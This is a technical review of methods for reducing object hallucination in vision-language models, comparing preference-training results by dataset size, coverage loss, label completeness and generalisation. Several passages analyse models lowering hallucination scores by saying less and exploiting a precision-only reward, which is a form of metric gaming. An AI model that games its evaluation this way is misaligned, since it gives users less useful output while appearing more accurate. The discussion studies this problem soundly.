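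As the model writes, REVERSE compares the probability of the unconfident tag with a threshold at the end of each phrase. The default threshold for LLaVA-1.5 is only 0.003, because the tag's probability is usually low even after a false phrase. If the probability exceeds the threshold, the model returns to the last confident phrase and tries again, with more randomness on each attempt. After ten failures it goes back to the previous sentence boundary, and after 50 it stops and warns the user. It can also name the suspect phrase in a hint added to the prompt.

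The paper separates the effect of training from the effect of these retries on AMBER's 1,004 images:

| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Hallucinated share of objects mentioned | Descriptions with a hallucination | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.8% | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| Training on the tagged set | 7.2% | 36.3% | 53.2% |
| With retries | 6.0% | 30.5% | 51.0% |
| With retries and hints | 6.0% | 30.4% | 52.2% |

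Training helped a little, because the model mentioned more of the real objects without increasing the number of descriptions with errors. But most of the reduction came from the retries. The tags are somewhat informative about where the errors are. The model started a retry in 63% of its descriptions. In the other 37%, 5.1% of the objects were hallucinated, compared with 7.2% overall, which implies about 8.4% in the descriptions where it started a retry.

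A stricter threshold of 0.0003 reduced the share of descriptions with a hallucination to 10.2%, but coverage fell to 26.9%. REVERSE brought no improvement on yes/no questions, where a retry has little text to revise. The paper doesn't compare the full set with smaller subsets, so it is unclear from these results whether the last million samples helped.

### From 600 pairs to 10,900

Lim and colleagues made such a comparison in April 2026, using preference pairs that LLaVA-1.5 wrote and corrected itself. In their method, AVES-DPO, two object detectors look for each object mentioned in a description. If they disagree, two versions of Qwen3-VL, a newer vision-language model, check the image. The same two models then check the attributes and relations of the objects that passed.

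The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 model is instructed to rewrite the description without mentioning any object that has already failed. The new description goes through the same checks. If it contains a new error, the model gets up to three rounds to produce a description without errors, and the sample is discarded if the model fails.

Lim and colleagues chose self-correction after a pilot on 200 hallucinated descriptions of COCO photographs. They had GPT-4V correct each description, had LLaVA-1.5 correct it as well, and measured how natural each correction was for LLaVA-1.5:

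$$M = \frac{1}{n^+}\ln \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid v, x) - \frac{1}{n^-}\ln \pi_\theta(y^- \mid v, x)$$

Here $y^+$ is the corrected description, $y^-$ is the original, and $n^+$ and $n^-$ are their lengths in tokens. $M$ was close to zero for LLaVA-1.5's own corrections and well below zero for GPT-4V's, so LLaVA-1.5 was much less likely to write anything like GPT-4V's corrections. The same difficulty led to OPA-DPO.

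They then trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on sets of different sizes. The CHAIR-S scores in the table come from descriptions of 500 COCO photographs, and the last two columns come from AMBER.

| Preference pairs | CHAIR-S | Descriptions with a hallucination | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 32.5% | 50.5% |
| 600 | 38.6% | 23.2% | 48.3% |
| 1,300 | 28.8% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| 2,600 | 22.6% | 16.1% | 44.4% |
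| 5,200 | 12.2% | 12.6% | 40.8% |
| 8,100 | 10.4% | 11.0% | 38.7% |
| 10,900 | 10.6% | 10.1% | 37.8% |

The first 600 pairs had a large effect, and each later addition had a smaller effect per pair. Lim and colleagues call 5,200 the practical optimum, because beyond it the error rate hardly improves while the descriptions keep losing detail. This falling coverage makes the lower error rates less valuable than they seem. Whether it means that the model has merely learned to say less is a separate question.

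After 5,200 pairs, CHAIR-S seems to stop falling, while AMBER's error rate keeps going down. Chance could explain much of this, since the difference between 12.2% and 10.6% is eight captions out of 500, and the difference between 10.4% and 10.6% is one. Lim and colleagues also added images from GQA to go beyond 5,200 pairs. CHAIR-S uses COCO photographs, so the later pairs may have been less relevant to that test.

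### Why a bigger set can do worse

Lim and colleagues also compare AVES-DPO with other published methods by number of samples, and the method with the largest set has the worst result. LLaVA-RLHF, which Sun and colleagues trained in 2023, is listed with 122,000 samples. Its 7-billion-parameter version has a CHAIR-S of 53.6%, against 51.4% for LLaVA-1.5 without this training. On AMBER, 42.5% of its descriptions contain a hallucination, against 32.5% for LLaVA-1.5. HALVA with 21,500 samples reaches a CHAIR-S of 41.4%, and SENTINEL with 8,600 reaches 12.6%.

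This result doesn't show that adding samples increases hallucination. Sun and colleagues collected only 10,000 human comparisons, so most of the 122,000 samples can't be hallucinations labelled by people. They also trained a separate scorer on those comparisons and used reinforcement learning instead of DPO, and the scorer rewarded general helpfulness as well as accuracy. The 13-billion-parameter version did slightly better than its starting model on CHAIR-S (47.0% against 50.4%) but worse on AMBER.

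One of Lim and colleagues' tests gives a better idea of how much the kind of sample can matter. They trained LLaVA-1.5 on 5,200 pairs with GPT-4V's answers, the same number as in their main set. CHAIR-S fell to 38.4%, almost exactly the rate reached with 600 self-corrected pairs, about a ninth as many. On AMBER, the share of descriptions with a hallucination barely fell, from 32.5% to 31.7%. Part of the self-corrected pairs' advantage may come from the checking, because the self-corrections drew on the verifiers' labels.

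### How soon the gains run out

In *TARS*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that the gains stopped even earlier. Their method is meant to stop the model from learning shallow patterns in the text during DPO. It uses CLIP to find the words in the prompt least related to the image, then masks or replaces them during training so that the model can't rely on their exact wording. A further loss term keeps the model's internal representations broadly stable when the words change.

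With 4,800 pairs, TARS reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5 7B's AMBER descriptions that contained a hallucination from 35.4% to 13.2%, while ordinary DPO reduced it to 26.4%. Most of the fall came with the first 1,800 pairs, and the gains levelled off after 3,600. Coverage rose from 51.7% to 59.6%, unlike in Lim and colleagues' experiment.

They also used a language model to write additional better answers, which expanded the 4,800 pairs to 28,800. With ordinary DPO, the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 26.4% to 16.0%, and coverage rose from 56.6% to 59.3%. With TARS, the same expansion lowered the share only from 13.2% to 12.3%, a drop of about nine descriptions out of 1,004.

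Zhang, Tao and colleagues conclude that changing how a model learns is "fundamentally more effective" than adding data. In their results, DPO with six times as many samples did not match TARS with the original set. But the expansion was a limited test of size, because it added new wordings of good answers and not necessarily new situations in which the model could make mistakes. TARS already makes the model less sensitive to wording, so it's not surprising that the extra wordings helped TARS so little.

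The evidence for continued gains comes from Feng, Wu and colleagues' *PEA-DPO* (August 2026). They start with 22,000 preference pairs on 13,000 images, taken from RLAIF-V. For each image, they make 30 versions, each with a random 9% of the pixels hidden, and keep the one that CLIP rates as least like the original, on the assumption that it hides something important. They then train on both the usual comparison of two answers and a contrast between the full image and the masked one.

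Both comparisons use a loss that drops to zero once the difference is large enough. For the two answers it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \max\big(0,\; \gamma - [\ell(v, y^+) - \ell(v, y^-)]\big)$$

where $\ell$ is an answer's average log-probability per token and $\gamma$ is the required difference, which Feng and colleagues set to 1.5. If the better answer averages −0.8 and the worse one −1.4, the difference is 0.6 and the loss is 0.9. If the worse answer falls to −2.5, the difference is 1.7 and the pair has no further effect until the difference shrinks again.

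The method already beat the untrained model with 2,800 pairs, and Feng and colleagues report that results on AMBER and MMHal-Bench kept improving as they added more pairs. With the full set, the share of LLaVA-1.5 7B's AMBER descriptions that contained a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 10.3%, but coverage also fell, from 51.0% to 46.7%.

TARS and PEA-DPO don't necessarily contradict each other. Feng and colleagues added pairs that cover new images, and their loss stops training the model on pairs it already gets right. Both could make extra pairs more useful, although neither study tests this explanation. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) reports results between the two, with some measures levelling off near 20,000 samples and others continuing to improve.

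### Beyond 100,000 pairs

Size comparisons rarely go past 100,000 preference pairs. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) could go that far in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* because their method, APASI, needs no labels from people or other models. LLaVA-1.5 describes an image, and this description becomes the better answer, even if it contains mistakes. The model then replaces about a fifth of the sentences without access to the image. Each new sentence begins with something like "There is a table" and names an object that the rest of the description doesn't mention but that often appears with the objects it does. The altered description becomes the worse answer.

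With 6,000 of these pairs, LLaVA-1.5 7B's CHAIR-S fell from 51.0% to 46.0%. It reached 38.1% with 23,000 pairs and 23.2% with 130,000, so it was still falling well past the sizes at which the other curves flattened. The largest set also included photographs from Visual Genome, so greater variety may also have contributed to the last improvement. The results don't include coverage, and F1 on POPE's yes/no questions fell from 85.9 to 85.0.

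But these pairs were not very efficient. The 130,000 pairs left LLaVA-1.5 with about the same CHAIR-S as Lim and colleagues' 2,600 pairs, which lowered it to 22.6% from nearly the same starting point. Lu and colleagues also found that the choice of false object could matter as much as the number of pairs. When they picked false objects at random instead of ones likely to appear alongside the real objects, 23,000 pairs lowered CHAIR-S only to 44.4%, close to the result for 6,000 of the normal pairs.

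A larger preference set doesn't guarantee a larger drop in hallucination. CLIP-DPO uses 750,000 pairs. According to *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025), a survey of these methods, a small model, MobileVLM-v2, generates its answers and CLIP ranks them. In results listed by Lu and colleagues, CLIP-DPO lowered the hallucinated share of objects that LLaVA-1.5 7B mentioned on AMBER from 7.8% to 7.2%, the same change that training on REVERSE's 1.3 million samples produced. Lim and colleagues lowered this share from 7.1% to 5.3% with 600 pairs. CLIP-DPO may have helped little because CLIP ranks answers poorly. In Liu, Ji and colleagues' test, CLIP often scored a hallucinated caption above the correct one.

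Other large sets serve broader purposes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, collected 120,000 comparisons from human annotators and trained LLaVA-OneVision 7B on them. Their headline results are a 19.5% improvement in conversation and a 60% improvement in safety. *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) describes MMPR, a set of about a million pairs used to train models in the InternVL family, mainly to improve reasoning. Developers can therefore build preference data on this scale, but gains in conversation or reasoning don't show how the hallucination rate changes with the number of samples.

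The lack of size curves for current models is a bigger gap. Lim and colleagues, Zhang, Tao and colleagues, Feng and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues all measured theirs on LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023. Newer models seem to gain less from the same kind of training. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* presents ViPSy, a June 2026 method in which the model writes several descriptions of an image using a list of objects that are probably in it, and a larger model picks the best and the worst. The table gives an average of hallucination scores from Object HalBench and AMBER.

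| Model | Before | After ViPSy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 25.2 | 3.7 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 9.5 | 8.2 | 14% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 7B | 6.7 | 5.8 | 12% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 8.7 | 6.8 | 22% |
| Kimi-VL A3B | 11.5 | 8.7 | 24% |

The newer models started with much lower scores, so the easiest errors were probably already gone. But after training, they all scored higher than LLaVA-1.5 did. They may describe more of each image and so have more chances to be wrong, but we can't tell from these averages. Either way, it would be risky to assume that a 2026 model would follow a curve measured on LLaVA-1.5.

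With about 23,000 pairs, APASI reduced CHAIR-S somewhat more on the newer Qwen2-VL 7B (2024), from 44.4% to 23.8%, than it did on LLaVA-1.5 with a set of the same size. So how much training helps depends on the method and the test as well as the model's age.

### Zero or a floor

The curves cover different ranges, so to make them comparable, the last column of this table shows how much the error rate falls when the number of pairs grows sixfold. It is calculated as if every sixfold increase within a range cut the rate by the same proportion. All results are for LLaVA-1.5 7B.

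| Experiment | Preference pairs | Descriptions with a hallucination | Cut from six times as many pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVES-DPO, COCO photographs | 600 → 10,900 | 38.6% → 10.6% | 55% |
| AVES-DPO, AMBER | 600 → 10,900 | 23.2% → 10.1% | 40% |
| Ordinary DPO, AMBER | 4,800 → 28,800 | 26.4% → 16.0% | 39% |
| TARS, AMBER | 4,800 → 28,800 | 13.2% → 12.3% | 7% |
| APASI, COCO photographs | 6,000 → 130,000 | 46.0% → 23.2% | 33% |

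Except with TARS, the cuts are substantial. But a rate that falls by a constant proportion never reaches zero, and each further point costs more samples than the last. For AVES-DPO on AMBER, this formula comes within one percentage point of every measured value:

$$E(n) \approx 23.2\% \times \left(\frac{n}{600}\right)^{-0.287}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs and $E(n)$ is the share of descriptions with a hallucination. If the formula continued to hold, halving the rate would take about 11 times as many pairs, and bringing it down to 1% would take around 35 million. Nobody should put much trust in an extrapolation that long, but it gives some idea of how slow the approach to zero would be even if no floor existed.

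Hallucination may well level off above zero. A curve that flattens at 5% also fits every measured value on AMBER to within about 1.5 points. A sample of 1,004 descriptions has a margin of error of about two points, so the measurements aren't precise enough to show which curve is right. At 130,000 pairs the predictions are still close, at 5.0% for the first curve and 6.7% for the second. At 1.3 million pairs they are 2.6% and 5.6%, and a test on AMBER could distinguish them. A set the size of REVERSE's, with pairs as good as Lim and colleagues', would therefore be large enough to show which curve is right for LLaVA-1.5.

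Results from other methods hint that LLaVA-1.5 7B may be close to its lowest possible hallucination rate on AMBER. AVES-DPO, PEA-DPO and ViPSy build their samples very differently, yet they leave hallucinations in 10.1%, 10.3% and 9.6% of its descriptions. But PEA-DPO and ViPSy reach 4.3% and 4.0% on Object HalBench, so any lower limit would depend on the test.

Some of the remaining errors could come from faulty labels, which more samples of the same quality wouldn't correct. When GPT-4o compared the two answers in 500 of Lim and colleagues' pairs, it preferred the one labelled as worse 11.3% of the time. Gaps in a benchmark's labels would also keep the measured rate above zero, even for a model that had stopped hallucinating. Actual hallucination could persist too if some visual detail never reaches the language model, unless the samples teach the model to leave such detail out.

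## Do trained models see better or say less?

Suppose a model names eight objects in each description, and each has a 5% chance of being absent from the image. If the errors are independent, the share of descriptions that name at least one absent object, called CHAIR-S, is $1 - 0.95^8$, or 34%. If the model names only four of the eight, picked at random, CHAIR-S falls to 19%, although the model is no better at telling which objects are there. CHAIR-I, the share of mentioned objects that are absent, stays at 5%. If the model instead drops the four objects it is least sure of, both scores fall, again without any improvement in its vision.

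AVES-DPO must have reduced hallucination partly by making the model mention fewer objects, since coverage on AMBER fell by a quarter with the largest set. But dropping a quarter of the objects at random would have lowered the share of descriptions with a hallucination only from 32.5% to about 25%, and it fell to 10.1%. So the model either became more likely to leave out doubtful objects or got better at recognising them.

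### How saying less improves the score

Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, call the shortcut of saying less "risk suppression". They tested six methods that change how a model generates text without training it. With LLaVA-NeXT 7B, errors and coverage mostly rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.73 on COCO photographs and 0.70 on AMBER. Two methods reduced errors on COCO without losing coverage, but none clearly improved both. Because the study didn't test training, it can't show how often training on labelled samples makes models say less.

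Declining to answer can similarly reduce the number of wrong answers on question benchmarks. If a model that gets 30 of 100 questions wrong declines half of the 100 at random, it gives only about 15 wrong answers, but about 30% of its answers are still wrong. Evaluations therefore need to report how often a model declines. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports this for HallusionBench. Its trained models declined fewer than 9% of the questions about images, and none did better than the untrained model by more than sampling error.

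The obvious remedy for captions is to reward coverage too. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, point out that a model can exploit a reward of 1 − CHAIR-I by naming fewer objects. They used the harmonic mean of precision and coverage instead:

$$R = \frac{2PC}{P + C}, \qquad P = 1 - \text{CHAIR-I}$$

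where $C$ is coverage. For the kitchen photograph, the caption "A woman at a table" has perfect precision but covers only 14% of the objects, so it earns 0.25. The longer caption with the invented microwave, which has a precision of 87.5% and a coverage of 50%, earns 0.64.

With this reward, InstructBLIP's CHAIR-S fell from 59.1% to 17.8% on COCO photographs, while coverage hardly changed, from 71.3% to 70.2%. Instructions written by hand to discourage hallucination lowered CHAIR-S only to 45.1% and cut coverage to 63.1%. The training adjusted only 20 vectors placed before the instruction and left the whole model frozen, so the vision encoder worked as before and the model made better use of what it already received. However, the reward and the test counted the same 80 kinds of object. Nguyen and colleagues describe the new captions as shorter and more focused, so some detail that COCO doesn't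 label may have disappeared.

### Stopping sooner

A model ends its answer by producing an end token. *Less is More* (Yue, Zhang and Jin, 2024) found that LLaVA-1.5 7B was more likely to produce this token when noise was added to the image, and less likely when a second image was attached or part of the text already written was hidden. The paper concluded that the model compares its description with the image and tends to stop when it has covered what it can make out. Supervised fine-tuning on long captions weakens this tendency, because it makes stopping less likely whenever the caption continues at a point where the model would have stopped.

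Their remedy leaves the end token out of the calculation wherever the training caption continues. If $z_j$ is the model's raw score for token $j$, the probability of the correct next token $y$ becomes

$$p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{j \neq \text{end}} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the model gives the end token a probability of 0.4 and the next word of the caption 0.3. The ordinary loss is 1.20, and training can reduce it by making the model less likely to stop. With the end token left out, the word's probability is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. Making the model less likely to stop no longer reduces the loss. Where the caption ends, the ordinary loss applies, so the model still learns to stop.

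Yue and colleagues trained several models this way on 23,000 detailed captions, without any negative samples.

| Model, before → after | Average length | CHAIR-S | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 100.6 → 79.7 | 50.0% → 40.2% | 77.1% → 75.7% |
| MiniGPT-v2 7B | 87.2 → 62.2 | 38.0% → 27.0% | 66.3% → 66.6% |
| LLaVA 7B | 57.8 → 39.9 | 35.4% → 27.0% | 64.8% → 57.1% |

MiniGPT-v2's descriptions became more than a quarter shorter without losing any coverage, so the cut text had added almost no real objects of the kinds COCO labels. The first LLaVA, whose descriptions were already short, lost a good deal of coverage. Yue and colleagues consider this loss "a beneficial compromise" because the models guess less. They also say their method deals with only the simplest cause of hallucination.

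### Words that depend on the image

A model can also name fewer objects without writing less. Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-Negative Tokens*, measured how much each token in a description depends on the image:

$$d = \frac{p - p^*}{\max(p, p^*)}$$

Here $p$ is the token's probability with the real image, and $p^*$ is its probability when the image is almost entirely noise. If "refrigerator" has a probability of 0.6 with the real image and 0.15 with the noisy one, $d$ is 0.75. If "microwave" has 0.3 with both, $d$ is zero, and the model is predicting the word from the text alone. In LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, most of the objects, real and invented, had a $d$ near zero.

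This suggests giving more weight in training to the words that depend on the image. Shen and colleagues tried this in supervised fine-tuning. They also tried the opposite, giving more weight to words that the real image makes less likely, most of which are not object names. Each table cell gives CHAIR-S, then coverage.

| Model and number of training samples | Equal weights | More weight on image-dependent words | More weight on words the image makes less likely |
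|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, 23,000 | 54.2%, 78.3% | 56.8%, 78.6% | 51.2%, 78.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, 150,000 | 57.0%, 78.7% | 52.2%, 79.3% | 48.8%, 77.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, 23,000 | 54.6%, 77.3% | 52.4%, 77.8% | 51.0%, 76.6% |
| PaliGemma 3B, 23,000 | 51.0%, 76.3% | 52.8%, 79.1% | 47.8%, 74.4% |
| Bunny 8B, 71,000 | 44.4%, 74.4% | 44.0%, 75.9% | 40.4%, 73.5% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that stressing image-dependent words produces richer descriptions with more hallucination. Coverage rose in all five cases, but CHAIR-S rose in only two, and each result comes from a single training run. The opposite weighting had a more consistent effect, lowering CHAIR-S in all five cases and coverage in four, while descriptions stayed about the same length. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that models trained this way become less likely to name additional objects.

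They also tested Yue and colleagues' method on PaliGemma. It brought CHAIR-S down to 15.8%, but the descriptions were less than half as long as with ordinary training, and coverage was only 56.1%.

### Why incomplete labels reward silence

*Beyond Saying Less* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the problem to missing labels. Suppose a model describes the kitchen photograph and training rewards it for each object that COCO's labels confirm. COCO has no label for aprons, so the model gets no reward for mentioning the woman's apron, although it is there, and no penalty for leaving it out. If training treats every unlisted object as absent, the model is penalized for mentioning the apron.

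Training also often gives a whole description a single score. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, and training makes an answer more likely if it scores above the group's average and less likely if it scores below. One invented microwave can therefore make the model less likely to mention a refrigerator that is in the image.

To fill in the missing labels, Long and colleagues built a dataset called DOPA (Dense Object Presence and Absence). It labels 160 kinds of object as present or absent in each of 5,000 photographs from COCO's training set. Of the 800,000 labels, about 54,000 are "present" and 746,000 "absent". The researchers chose the 160 kinds from objects often mentioned by Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the model to be trained. GPT-5.5 grouped these mentions into a draft list, which the researchers revised by hand and extended with 894 alternative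 names.

Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, judged one object in one photograph at a time. Long and colleagues instructed it to go by what was visible, not what was likely, and to choose "absent" when unsure. They then looked for difficult cases and wrote more precise instructions for them. For example, a framed poster didn't count as a book, and the model judged chairs and benches together because it had confused them. For each kind of object, people checked a random sample of 30 judgements. If the sample contained errors, the researchers revised the instructions and drew another 30, repeating this until a sample had none.

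Zero errors in 30 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 10% for that object. Nearly half of the 160 kinds of object appear in fewer than 100 of the 5,000 photographs, so a random 30 would usually include none that contain the object. The check could therefore easily pass a judge that fails to detect rare objects, and training would then penalize the model for mentioning them correctly.

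Even labels made by people contain errors. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) re-examined the COCO labels behind POPE and found that 9.3% of the "yes" answers were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Of the "no" answers, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous.

### A separate reward for each part of a sentence

Long and colleagues' training method, SCAPO, splits a description into parts of sentences and looks up the objects in each part. Let $n_{\text{abs}}$ be the number of absent objects in a part, $n_{\text{new}}$ the number of real objects that the description hasn't mentioned before, and $n_{\text{rep}}$ the number of real objects it repeats. With the settings they used, the reward is

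$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } n_{\text{abs}} \geq 1 \\ +1 & \text{if } n_{\text{abs}} = 0 \text{ and } n_{\text{new}} \geq 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } n_{\text{abs}} = n_{\text{new}} = 0 \text{ and } n_{\text{rep}} \geq 1 \\ -0.1 & \text{if the part names none of the 160 kinds} \end{cases}$$

A model might describe an image as "A woman cuts bread at a table, a cat sits under a chair, a microwave stands beside the refrigerator, and the room feels warm." The first two parts score +1 each. The third scores −1 because the microwave is invented, even though the refrigerator is real. The last scores −0.1 because it names no object, a penalty that discourages the model from filling space with safe remarks. Training makes the words in the first two parts more likely and those in the others less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

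If a part names one new object that is present with probability $p$, the expected reward is $p - (1 - p)$, or $2p - 1$. This is positive whenever $p$ is above 50%, so the model can gain by naming an object without being very sure of it. With a penalty of 9 for an absent object instead of 1, the expected reward would be positive only when $p$ is above 90%, but the model would probably leave out more real objects.

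Long and colleagues compared SCAPO with other methods using a caption score, the same harmonic mean that Nguyen and colleagues used as a reward. On AMBER, Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 76.5 before training, 77.7 after ordinary DPO, 69.9 after GRPO and 82.8 after SCAPO. GRPO used the same DOPA labels, so complete labels alone weren't enough. Unless GRPO made the model hallucinate more, a score of 69.9 implies that coverage fell from 64% to about 54% or 55%.

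They also tried rewarding whole descriptions directly. Penalising only hallucination cut the hallucination rate to 4% during training, but coverage collapsed. Rewarding the caption score raised both coverage and hallucination, the latter to 17%. Nguyen and colleagues had much more success with a similar reward, perhaps because more than a quarter of the objects InstructBLIP mentioned before training were not in the images, which left many easy errors to remove.

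### More detail, but not fewer inventions

To test the labels separately, Long and colleagues trained the model with SCAPO twice, once using COCO's labels and once using DOPA's. Each cell in the first three rows gives CHAIR-I, then coverage.

| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Before | SCAPO with COCO's labels | SCAPO with DOPA's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs, COCO's 80 kinds | 15.1%, 64.3% | 13.9%, 78.8% | 13.4%, 73.7% |
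| COCO photographs, DOPA's 160 kinds | 11.8%, 50.5% | 11.6%, 52.0% | 9.4%, 69.6% |
| AMBER | 4.9%, 64.0% | 4.6%, 66.1% | 4.8%, 73.2% |
| MMHal-Bench, hallucinated answers | 39.6% | 34.4% | 33.3% |

When trained with COCO's labels, the model named far more of the objects COCO lists but hardly any more of the others. With DOPA's labels, coverage rose on all three measures. It rose by nine points on AMBER, which is the best test of the three because it has its own photographs and labels. On a separate measure that doesn't depend on a fixed list of objects, SCAPO kept about as many facts in each description as the original model. GRPO had cut the average in detailed descriptions from 41.6 facts to 31.7.

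Hallucination changed much less. On AMBER, the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image fell from 4.9% to 4.8%, but the model now names more objects, which implies about 12% more invented objects per description. On the COCO photographs, the number of invented objects per description also rose by about 7% when counted with DOPA's labels, and stayed level when counted with COCO's. On MMHal-Bench, the model hallucinated in 32 of its 96 answers, down from 38. Complete labels, with a separate reward for each part, can therefore remove the loss of detail that usually comes with this kind of training, but SCAPO didn't remove hallucination.

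There is also little sign that the model sees better. Long and colleagues kept the vision encoder frozen, so it must already have captured the extra objects well enough for the model to name them. Accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions rose from 83.9% to 87.4%, but the trained model described the image first and then answered with its description in view. The untrained model reached 86.9% in the same way, so training added only half a percentage point.

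The newer Qwen3-VL also gained from SCAPO, though less. Its caption score on AMBER rose from 76.0 to 78.8.

### What complete labels would cost for attributes and relations

DOPA covers only whether objects are present. A description can also be wrong about a colour or about who is holding what, and the number of possible claims of this kind is much larger. For an image with $n$ objects, $A$ possible attributes and $Q$ possible relations, complete labelling takes

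$$nA \ \text{attribute judgements} \quad \text{and} \quad n(n-1)Q \ \text{relation judgements}$$

Each relation needs a judgement in both directions, because a cat under a chair is different from a chair under a cat. DOPA's photographs contain about 11 of its 160 kinds of object on average. Pham, Kafle and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Predict Visual Attributes in the Wild*, use 620 attributes, and *Panoptic Scene Graph Generation* (2022) uses 56 relations. With those lists, and counting each kind of object once, the sums are:

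| Labels | Judgements per photograph | For 5,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Objects (DOPA) | 160 | 0.8 million |
| Attributes | 6,820 | 34 million |
| Relations | 6,160 | 31 million |

At ten seconds per judgement, one person working full time would need about a year to label the objects and about 90 years to label the rest. Pham and colleagues call exhaustive attribute labels "prohibitively expensive". Their dataset has 927,000 labels for 261,000 objects, about 0.6% of all possible labels.

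Relation datasets are also far from complete. Lorenz, Phatak and colleagues (2025) report in *CoPa-SG* that existing datasets label at least one relation for only 3.4% to 12.6% of the object pairs in their images. They produced complete labels by generating 1,200 indoor scenes on a computer and calculating the relations from the 3D geometry, which gave about 2,400 relations per image. This works for relations such as "behind" and "touching", but geometry alone can't establish that a woman is cutting bread, and the scenes aren't photographs.

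Missing relation labels seem to train models to leave out relations, just as missing object labels train them to leave out objects. *ReLIC-SGG* (2026) tested whether models that list the relations in an image could find true relations missing from the original labels. Earlier models found between 21% and 34% of them, while a model trained to treat unlabelled relations as possibly true found 46%.

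A machine judge could make 65 million judgements, but if it were wrong 1% of the time, each photograph would have one or two wrong object labels and about 130 wrong labels for attributes and relations.

Checking only the claims in the model's descriptions may take fewer judgements than building a complete table of labels. SCAPO's reward never uses the labels of objects that a description doesn't mention, so the complete table mainly avoids further calls to a judge during training. SCAPO's training run produced about 320,000 descriptions. At 40 claims each, checking every claim would take about 13 million judgements, a fifth of the number needed for complete attribute and relation labels, but a new training run would need many of them again.

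*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to split each caption into separate claims and a vision-language model to check them against the image. It also rewards coverage, which it measures by comparing the claims with a reference caption written by GPT-5-mini. Because a model can raise its precision by writing less and its coverage by writing more, the method withholds part of the reward from captions that are much shorter or longer than the reference. Qwen2.5-VL 7B's score on a combined measure of correctness and completeness rose from 46.0 to 53.4, and its captions became longer. But the model earns no coverage reward for a true detail that the reference caption leaves out.

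## Do the gains carry over to other errors, images and uses?

Most of the gains so far have been measured on tests that closely resemble the training data. Both use everyday photographs and deal mainly with absent objects. If training has taught models the general rule of saying only what an image supports, the gains should carry over to misleading questions, unfamiliar photographs and medical images.

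### Questions that assume something false

HalluScope, the benchmark in *When Prompts Override Vision*, has four questions for each photograph. For a photograph of a kitchen, the first three might be whether there is a refrigerator (present), a surfboard (absent and unrelated) and a microwave (absent but plausible). The fourth might be "What colour is the microwave?", which the model passes if its answer doesn't assume there is a microwave.

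To choose a plausible absent object, the researchers calculate how strongly it goes with each object in the photograph:

$$\text{PMI}(a, b) = \ln \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here $P(a)$ is the share of photographs that contain object $a$, and $P(a,b)$ is the share that contain both $a$ and $b$. If microwaves appear in 2% of photographs, refrigerators in 4% and both in 1%, the score is $\ln 12.5$, or about 2.5. For each object absent from a photograph, the researchers add up its positive scores with the objects present, then choose the absent object with the highest total.

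The table gives the share of correct answers on 3,000 COCO photographs, without any extra training.

| Model | Present object | Unrelated absent object | Plausible absent object | False assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 94.8% | 91.1% | 54.6% | 6.3% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 98.6% | 94.1% | 64.9% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 94.0% | 97.2% | 81.5% | 64.8% |

The researchers conclude that models see well enough and that most hallucination comes from text and background knowledge. The first two columns are weak evidence for this, because ruling out a surfboard in a kitchen takes much less careful looking than ruling out a microwave. The last two columns are better evidence because they cover the same absent object in the same photograph, and Qwen2.5-VL does 17 points worse when the question is worded as if the object were there.

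The training method, HalluVL-DPO, uses 20,000 preference pairs of five kinds. Four kinds cover questions that make a false assumption, questions that make a true one, whether an object is present, and descriptions of the whole image. The model being trained writes both answers in these pairs, with hints in the prompt that steer it towards the truth or away from it. In the fifth kind, attribute pairs, the question is about an object in the image, and GPT-5-mini writes the worse answer, which gets a detail wrong, such as the colour of an apron.

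When only one of the two prompts had a hint, Qwen2-VL's better descriptions averaged 95 tokens and its worse ones 185. Training on only these pairs shortened its captions by more than 70%. The researchers made the lengths nearly equal by putting a true hint in one prompt and a false hint in the other, or by inserting an invented object into an existing description.

| Before → after HalluVL-DPO | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2-VL 7B |
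|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to a present object | 94.9% → 87.4% | 93.3% → 93.4% |
| "No" to a plausible absent object | 58.5% → 76.5% | 85.3% → 83.3% |
| Rejects a false assumption (HalluScope) | 5.9% → 83.5% | 58.0% → 80.4% |
| Rejects a false assumption (CP-Bench) | 0.5% → 71.2% | 19.2% → 63.4% |
| Accepts a true assumption (CP-Bench) | 100% → 75.5% | 88.0% → 75.3% |
| Captions with an absent object (CHAIR-S) | 53.0% → 12.0% | 37.8% → 23.4% |

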